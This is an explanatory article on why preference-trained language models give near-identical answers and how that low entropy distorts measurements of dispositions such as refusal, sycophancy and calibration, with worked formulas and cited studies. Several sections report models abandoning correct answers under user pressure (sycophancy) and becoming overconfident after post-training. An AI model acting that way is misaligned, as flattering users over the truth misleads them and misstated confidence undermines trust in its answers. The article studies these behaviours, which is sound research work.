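# How low output entropy after preference training affects the measurement of language model dispositions

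## Output entropy, dispositions and the measurement problem

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Researchers usually measure a model's dispositions, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests or agree with mistaken users, by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. With the chat models that companies release, the share of answers that show the disposition is often at or near 0% or 100%. These models have gone through preference training, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer. Afterwards, they tend to give nearly the same answer every time, which means their outputs have low entropy.

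A count of 100% alone doesn't show whether training has all but removed the alternative or whether a small change in wording would still bring it out.

Much of the evaluation literature calls dispositions "propensities". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define propensities as systematic tendencies of a model to produce particular behaviours, and criticise evaluations for often reducing them to a single summary statistic. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites sources that suggest taking propensities into account, including the EU's AI Code of Practice.

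### From logits to sampled text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the prompt "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest going to other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the prompt and repeats the process with the longer text. The network returns the same probabilities every time it receives the same prompt, apart from small numerical effects, so answers vary because of the random draws.

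What the network computes first is a logit for each token, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the provider sets when generating text. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Suppose two tokens hold all the probability and their logits differ by 2. At $T=1$ the leading token comes up 88% of the time. Dividing the logits by $T=0.5$ widens the gap to 4 and raises that share to 98%, while dividing them by $T=2$ narrows the gap to 1 and lowers the share to 73%. At $T=0$, by convention, the program takes the top token. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Text Generation*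 that peaked distributions give repetitive text and flat ones give incoherent text.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick from a range, found that the uneven choices came from the model itself rather than from temperature and similar settings, which lie outside the trained network. The study checked this by computing the model's own probabilities for every candidate number. With a range of 30 and temperature 1, a common sampler setting that discards the least likely tokens added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1.

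### Entropy of an answer

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and it is zero when one answer is certain. If a model gives two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is $0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.4 \times 0.916 = 0.673$ nats, close to the two-answer maximum of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If the probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%, the entropy is $0.999 \times 0.0010 + 0.001 \times 6.908 = 0.0079$ nats, about 85 times smaller.

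These figures describe the answers, and a model can vary its wording while giving the same answer. It might phrase a refusal in fifty ways and still refuse every time. Measuring a disposition therefore calls for the entropy over answers, with differently worded versions of the same answer grouped together. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows what this grouping involves. Its model chose between two brands of nappies, or neither, 16,000 times across 16 price scenarios. The token that unambiguously settled the choice came at position 6.29 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.81, so its position varied between replies. The paper distinguishes "model choice", the answer produced by sampling, from "model belief", the probabilities at that deciding token. Evaluators can use either one. A sampled measurement counts generated answers, while a logit-based measurement reads the probabilities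 of fixed answer tokens.

### From base model to chat model

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions paired with good responses. Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of model outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks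 with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. The released product is the chat model, which studies often call "instruction-tuned" or, as in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), "aligned". A few open projects, including OLMo-2, also publish the intermediate versions, so outsiders can measure the same network at each stage. Released models' responses often vary less than people's. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), on scenarios that divided human participants, all 25 models settled on one action far more consistently than the participants did.

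### The margin

For two competing answers A and B, the margin is the difference of their log-probabilities:

$$g = \ln p(A) - \ln p(B)$$

If each answer is a single token, the softmax denominator cancels and $g$ at temperature 1 is simply the difference between the two logits. If A and B between them hold all the probability, then

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

which is the logistic function. (If other answers take some of the probability, the formula gives A's share of what A and B hold together.) The margin runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, while the probability has to squeeze into the space between 0 and 1, and most of the squeezing happens near the ends.

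| Margin (nats) | Probability of the leading answer | Rival answer appears | Drop in probability if the margin shrinks by 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 time in 2 | 23 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1 time in 8 | 15 points |
| 5 | 99.33% | 1 time in 149 | 1.1 points |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 1 time in 163,000 | 0.001 points |

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines how compression changes a model's choices, uses the general rule behind the last column. A small change $\Delta g$ in the margin $g$ moves the probability by about $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,\Delta g$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)$ is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.0066 at 5 nats and 0.000006 at 12. The same change in the logits can therefore reverse a choice or have no visible effect, depending on the model's initial margin.

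### How often, and how strongly

"Disposition" here can mean either how often a behaviour occurs under stated conditions or the underlying strength of the model's leaning towards that behaviour, which the margin expresses.

Philosophers face a similar difficulty with dispositions such as fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a glass in protective packing, which doesn't break when struck but which most people would still call fragile. Two things can therefore differ in their dispositions even if they never behave differently. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose that one glass is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases, where the cases cover all the circumstances in which someone might strike it. On that account, a disposition is a kind of frequency, taken over many variants of a situation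 instead of over repeats of a single one. The encyclopedia also notes that it's very hard to say what a proportion of such cases means, or how much weight each should carry. Anyone who writes twenty rewordings of a prompt to see whether a chat model's answer holds up is choosing which cases to count and how to weight them.

Low entropy does not prevent us from measuring how often a model gives a particular answer at a fixed prompt. If a model complies with a request once in a thousand draws, its entropy of 0.008 nats is another description of that same frequency. A sample of 100 draws will probably miss the rare answer, but taking more draws solves this problem.

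However, output entropy has to be measured with the prompt held fixed. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, the model picked the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time, even though only the six-month option could pay out in time. Closer analysis showed that the choices polarized by the position of the options in the prompt, which can look like indecision when the results are pooled. An average over prompts can be near 50% while the answers to individual prompts are near the extremes, so a pooled rate gives little information about the entropy at any one prompt.

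A test can easily miss a bias that only tilts a system's choices. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has some bias toward red objects and must pick whichever pot holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200, even a fairly strong preference for red leaves the choice unchanged, so systems with quite different biases all take the blue pot. If the blue pot holds $101 instead, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong choice. The bias is present in both cases, but the first choice doesn't reveal it.

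The same thing happens with refusals. Suppose an evaluator sends a request that should be refused to two chat models, A and B, 100 times each at temperature 1, and both refuse every time. Model A refuses by a margin of about 5 nats and model B by 12. Model A's actual refusal rate is therefore 99.3%, which gave it a 51% chance of refusing all 100 times. Model B's chance was above 99.9%. Now suppose the request is reworded in a way that shifts both margins 6 nats toward compliance. Model A's margin falls to −1 and it refuses about 27% of the time, while model B's falls to 6 and it refuses 99.8% of the time.

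The same sort of problem occurs in real models. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked 56 open models multiple-choice questions, with and without pressure toward a wrong answer. Sycophancy here means dropping a correct answer to please someone. A model switches only when the pressure shifts its margin by more than the margin it began with, so the switching rate mixes how firmly the model held the answer with how hard the pressure pushed it. When the smallest and largest base models in each family were compared, the larger one kept the higher margin under pressure in 81.0% of paired observations. Yet the switching rate among base models showed no reliable relation to size, which on its own would suggest that larger base models resist pressure no better than small ones.

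*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measurement on 13 published checkpoints. Within a checkpoint, the shift in the margin caused by the sentence "I think the answer is X" differed at most two- or threefold between loosely and firmly held answers, while the starting margins differed by much more. Whether the answer changed depended mostly on the starting margin. A model can therefore have a low switching rate only because it holds its answers firmly, even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as any other model does.

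A wide margin can protect a model's answer against one kind of push but not another. When Yao and colleagues put a sentence before the question, a wide margin protected the post-trained OLMo-2 models' most firmly held answers. When they sent the same sentence as a follow-up, after the models had answered, the models switched on every one of those items. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a result that points the same way. When models restated their answers in open text, their ranking with a user who stated an opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking with a user who disputed the answer. A margin, like a frequency, is specific to the prompt that produced it. Arithmetic like the two-model example above works only for a push of known size.

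### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when scores sit so close to the top of a measure's range that real differences no longer show. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom, and the term saturation covers both. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an alignment evaluation of 24 models, found saturation on several behaviours, including harmful content (average score 4.65) and corrigibility, the acceptance of human oversight (4.60). Scores on these behaviours cluster near the maximum and vary little between models. The paper says that current models may handle these situations reliably, or that the scenarios may be too easy to distinguish the better models.

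The counting procedure can also limit the preference strength that is recorded. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge model chose between two answers four times per prompt, and a smoothing formula converted the tally into log-odds. The strongest preference this method can record, four choices out of four, is $\ln(4.5/0.5) = \ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. The judge's four choices agreed on 73 to 79% of prompts, so roughly three prompts in four were recorded at this maximum, where a real margin of 3 nats is indistinguishable from one of 12.

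Low output entropy can limit what a language model's choice probabilities reveal, even when they are read directly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues for reading them directly because research with people has to infer choice probabilities from repeated trials, whereas a language model's are already available. Kang (2026) tried this in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, using the same small Qwen model that took the undeliverable money. In the main version of the test, the yes/no probabilities were near-deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Kang warns that such a distribution may carry almost no information beyond which answer comes top. That is plainly right on the probability scale. On the margin scale, 5 nats and 12 nats are still far apart, even though both round to certainty, and whether that difference corresponds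 to anything in the model's behaviour is an empirical question.

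## Why post-training narrows outputs, and at which stage

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certain answer, and the reason lies in the quantity it maximises. In RLHF, developers adjust the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. For a given prompt, the quantity is

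$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Developers choose $\beta$, the penalty per nat.

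### The optimum and the margin

The probabilities that maximise this quantity have a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof of this known result. Dividing the original quantity by $\beta$ and collecting everything into one logarithm gives

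$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right] = \ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$.

To get the margin between two answers A and B, take the logarithm of $\pi^*$ for each and subtract. $Z$ cancels:

$$g^* = g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

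The trained model's margin is the reference model's margin plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, a margin of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ nats. If the reward model scores A one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin grows by 10 nats to 10.405, and the trained model answers B about once in 33,000 draws. If A and B earn equal rewards, the split stays at 60/40.

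The penalty for leaving the reference model does little to prevent this because it is much smaller than the reward gained. A model that always answers A is $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats away from the 60/40 reference, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.05 points of reward. The average reward rises by 0.4, because the 40% of responses that used to be B each gain a point.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the share of raters who prefer A to B is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer A. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the raters' log-odds by ten and adds the result to the reference model's log-odds. The table gives the share of answer A at the optimum for the same 60/40 reference model.

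| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 62% | 80% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 98.9% | 99.98% |
| 73% | 1 | 80% | 99.997% | over 99.9999% |

DPO has the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies. But training runs can end far from it, and reward models differ in scale, so the table can't predict the margins of any particular released model.

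### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear from a model's answers, "preference collapse". Their simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one response, the reward model scores it slightly higher, and the model maximises average reward by giving that response every time. A KL penalty can soften this considerably. A 51/49 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, which at $\beta = 0.1$ adds 0.4 nats to the preferred response's log-odds, so a reference model split 50/50 ends up near 60/40. At $\beta = 0.001$ the same gap adds 40 nats, and the minority answer almost never appears.

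Their main complaint, however, is that the reference model's own leaning still affects the trained model's answers, so the trained model would not match raters even if the reward model captured their preferences perfectly. For example, if $\beta = 1$, the reference model answers A 99% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer B, the trained model still answers A 97.7% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards entropy, which at the optimum makes the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences. Used alone, this term ruined the text of a small model, OPT-1.3B, so they kept the reference model to guard against implausible responses. This version reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

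They also report that preference collapse happens in practice, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They sampled two full responses to each prompt and found that the reference model's relative probability for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1. As they point out, a response's probability shrinks with every token, so two responses of different lengths will nearly always have very unequal probabilities. This can happen even when the model's probability is split evenly between the answers those responses express.

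In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examine more generally why models concentrate on one or a few outputs, which is called mode collapse. They show that under common settings, such as a low $\beta$ or equal rewards for every correct answer, the optimum itself tends to put most of its probability on a single high-reward region. A better training algorithm would only reach that narrow optimum more accurately. Rewarding entropy instead of closeness to a reference model doesn't solve the problem, because a linear difference in reward still becomes an exponential ratio of probabilities.

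*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. This explanation is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' argument, though the two seem opposed. It focuses on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, which is added to the term Xiao and colleagues focus on, $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Raising $\beta$ shrinks the reward term and gives the reference model's leaning more influence, which helps only if the reference model's outputs were varied to begin with.

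The two parts of the sum mean different things to someone measuring dispositions. A chat model with a 10-nat margin has the same probabilities whether preference training created that tendency through rewards or left unchanged a tendency the reference model already had.

### Ties, and the taste for typical text

Many requests, such as for a joke or a random number, have several answers that deserve the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that when two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Preference training of this idealised kind would therefore keep a 60/40 split between two equally rewarded jokes.

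Even a small difference in reward would shift the probabilities, though. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.04 points of reward for B would change a 60/40 split between A and B to 50/50, and the same bonus for A would change it to 69/31. So a slight but consistent preference among raters could have a large effect on questions where the answers would otherwise earn equal reward.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have such a taste, for text that is familiar and predictable. They call it typicality bias and base it on psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have met before. In their model, the reward is

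$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$g^* = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right) g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(A) - r_{\mathrm{true}}(B)}{\beta}$$

The reference model's margin between two answers is now multiplied by a number greater than 1. When the answers are equally useful, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the answer that was already more likely becomes even more likely.

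Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Responses to which a base model assigned higher probability got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split between equally useful answers into a 94/6 split.

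That last figure is only a rough illustration, since the estimates use log-probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of the entire response. Some of what Zhang and colleagues count as bias could also be raters recognising better writing. Equally correct responses aren't necessarily equally useful, and a response that a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised.

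### The dispute over text-davinci-002

Researchers were arguing about the cause before any of these analyses appeared. In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which a researcher who writes as janus described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave almost the same reply whenever it was asked whether bugs are real, even at temperature 1. The model often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When the request to text-davinci-002 was worded differently, the most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%.

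The behaviour persists in newer models. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

Two of janus's observations suggest that post-training did more than sharpen the model's earlier probabilities, which is all a pure typicality bias would do. If it had only sharpened them, a higher temperature should have restored much of the spread. But the stock replies changed little at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 the text broke down into nonsense before it strayed far from the template. Sharpening should also have preserved the ranking of numbers, but text-davinci-002's ranking looked unrelated to davinci's, except that both gave 42 a high probability.

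Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. After learning from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, Janus changed the title and added a correction. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model with supervised learning on highly rated samples, starting from a base model other than davinci. The observations still held, but they now showed that a training method other than RLHF could produce the effect.

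Other researchers at Conjecture then gave the random-number prompt to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 did not recur, and on some prompts the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models compared. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than supervised fine-tuning, and pointed out that RLHF at least has a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the earlier one. But the 60/40 example shows that half a nat of divergence is enough to eliminate one of two common answers, so the penalty protects against collapse less than they supposed.

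Critics also objected that the follow-up measured next-token entropy, which can be high at every word even if a model brings each story to the same ending. Conjecture had already mentioned an RLHF-trained model whose stories kept leading to wedding parties. A handful of prompts on three models whose training was partly secret could not settle the question. Later studies compare models whose training the researchers controlled or could look up.

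### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a model before and after preference training. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained the resulting model further with RLHF, using $\beta = 0.05$, so the difference between the two models is due to RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1 and scored how much those 16 differed from one another.

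Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced variety in the wording and meaning of summaries. Their third measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. They also saw no meaningful differences in initial tests on instruction-following models, though they suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

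In the summarization experiments, raising the KL penalty to keep the model closer to its supervised starting point further reduced the variety of summaries. This seems to conflict with the formula for the optimum, in which a higher penalty coefficient $\beta$ restores the reference model's spread. But the formula describes the result of perfect optimization, and actual training runs may end elsewhere, so developers can't assume that raising $\beta$ preserves variety.

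Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference data, can also narrow a model's outputs. It raises the probability of the example answers, so if the examples resemble one another, the model learns a narrow set of answers. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned two base models on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and measured the entropy of the first token of the reply. The entropy fell in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0.227 nats after one pass through the data to 0.120 after 5.8 passes, though not steadily. It fell from 0.399 to 0.185 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

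The Qwen model could still solve the problems. At every stage of the fine-tuning, its estimated chance of producing at least one correct solution in 64 attempts was between 90% and 93%.

Aphale and Liu then trained the Qwen checkpoints with reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passed its tests. On the entropy measure they tracked during this training, the lightly fine-tuned checkpoint lost 37% and the most heavily fine-tuned one lost 78%. A model that starts reinforcement learning with little variety in its outputs can therefore lose a larger share of it. Adding a KL penalty did not solve this problem for the narrowest checkpoint.

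### Three training routes from one base model

Earlier studies had variously blamed DPO, the reward step and supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They used OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, and compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model:

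- The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct models went through the same three kinds of training, with supervised examples from a wider range of sources and no reasoning traces.
- The RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

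Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing. They removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers. A separate model converted each answer to a vector representing its meaning, and semantic diversity measures how far apart the 16 vectors are. The table gives each change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

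| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at supervised fine-tuning and Instruct as collapsing at DPO. This is clearly right for Think, but Instruct is more complicated because its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Diversity then rose 24 points when Instruct was trained on the broader data, and fell 23 points at DPO and 5 at reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much diversity broad supervised fine-tuning would have removed if applied directly to the base model. Even on the paper's accounting, the supervised stage reduced Instruct's diversity more than DPO did.

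DPO's effect depended heavily on the starting model. It removed 37% of the diversity remaining in Instruct and about 10% of that remaining in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that has already narrowed produces preferred and rejected responses that are much alike, which leaves DPO little contrast to learn from. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, diversity rose slightly after DPO.

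The RL-Zero result seems to conflict with a simple reading of the theory. These models trained with no KL penalty, so the optimum puts all the probability on the best-scoring responses, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. However, they solved only 50 to 61% of arithmetic word problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Much of their diversity consisted of wrong answers that more effective training would have removed.

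Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost diversity was worth keeping by measuring diversity again among only the correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was narrowing among good responses. On one coding benchmark, less than 10% remained. Researchers studying dispositions can't use this check to tell whether the answers that disappeared were mistakes or tendencies, because opinions and refusals have no answer key.

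Turning off the Think models' reasoning did not restore diversity on any kind of task, though accuracy dropped on the harder ones. Making a model answer directly is therefore unlikely to show an evaluator much more of its range.

### Diversity of words, meanings and positions

These studies use "diversity" to mean several quantities, which don't always rise and fall together. On the story-writing task, the final Think model's stories were more similar in meaning than the base model's, but their wording was more varied. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final model, while the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

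In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern within long replies. They sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF-trained models, adjusting the sampling so that both had similar variety in short word sequences. The RLHF models' replies to the same prompt still shared long passages, word for word and in the same order, with freer text in between. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 of the 100 replies. Li and colleagues think these fixed passages work like an outline, which helps a model keep a long reply coherent but limits what it can write.

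The same study shows that low entropy depends on the preceding text. When RLHF models continued text they had generated, the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human-written text, they spread probability over slightly more tokens than base models did. A researcher who measured entropy only on human-written documents could conclude that RLHF had hardly narrowed the model.

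Kirk and colleagues also measured variety across prompts by comparing single summaries of different posts. RLHF summaries were only slightly less varied than those from supervised fine-tuning, even though RLHF's 16 summaries of any one post were much more alike. They take the small drop across posts as evidence that RLHF pushes text toward one style whatever the input. The reward model alone doesn't explain the drop, because when they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 supervised summaries, variety across posts was no lower on the measures of wording and meaning.

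The variety of positions a model takes is the quantity closest to a disposition. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, the Think models lost 78% of their semantic diversity. Yet Karouzos and colleagues found that these models' outputs contradicted one another more often than they agreed, which was not true of the Instruct models. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or just inconsistency.

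### How much to blame on preference training

Most studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of post-training. Li and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 2 and OLMo and attributed the fixed passages to RLHF, but supervised fine-tuning may be partly or even mainly responsible. The effects also can't be separated for any closed model whose developer releases only the final version.

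In studies that separate the training stages, preference training narrows outputs, but by widely varying amounts. The effect was large in Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiments. In OLMo 3, preference training reduced diversity by 23 points in one model and 4 in another, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it more in both. These results show that it is too simple to say either that RLHF causes mode collapse or that preference training does nothing special.

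None of these experiments measured margins on the kinds of questions used in disposition tests, such as whether to comply with a dangerous request. The formula for the optimum suggests that such questions may behave differently from requests for jokes and random numbers. Raters who follow a safety policy will consistently prefer refusals, which creates a consistent reward gap. Dividing that gap by a small $\beta$ gives a wide margin. Low entropy would then reflect a real change in the model's tendencies from preference training. When a model is asked for a random number, no answer deserves more reward than another, so a strong favourite is more likely to be a side effect of training than something the developers intended.

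## What a model's probability means after calibration is lost

A chat model asked whether a drug is safe in pregnancy might give "yes" a probability of 99.9%. An evaluator could read that number as the model's confidence that the drug is safe, or only as how often the model will answer "yes". In a base model, the two readings often nearly agree on factual questions. After preference training they can diverge, so evaluators have to decide which one they intend to measure.

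### Why text prediction rewards calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: of the answers it gives a probability of 70%, 70% are correct. Training on text pushes a model towards this. The loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a large set of questions that the model can't tell apart, where the text goes on to answer A in 70% of cases and B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average loss is

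$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61 nats, compared with 0.76 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. Statisticians call a loss proper if, like this one, it is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency.

Suppose training instead gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which rises until $p = 1$. A KL penalty stops the model just short of that. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model at 70/30, the average reward gap of 0.4 adds 4 nats to a log-odds margin of 0.85, so the trained model gives A a probability of 99.2%, even though A is correct on only 70% of these questions.

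Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about text prediction to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its top answer in all such cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They also make the plausible assumption that training on text finds these adjustments, but they expect it to hold only where the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

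To test this, they sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 such evaluations. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when only a weak plurality of the 50 replies gave it. A base model's probabilities are therefore a good guide to accuracy only under some conditions.

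### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions:

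| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

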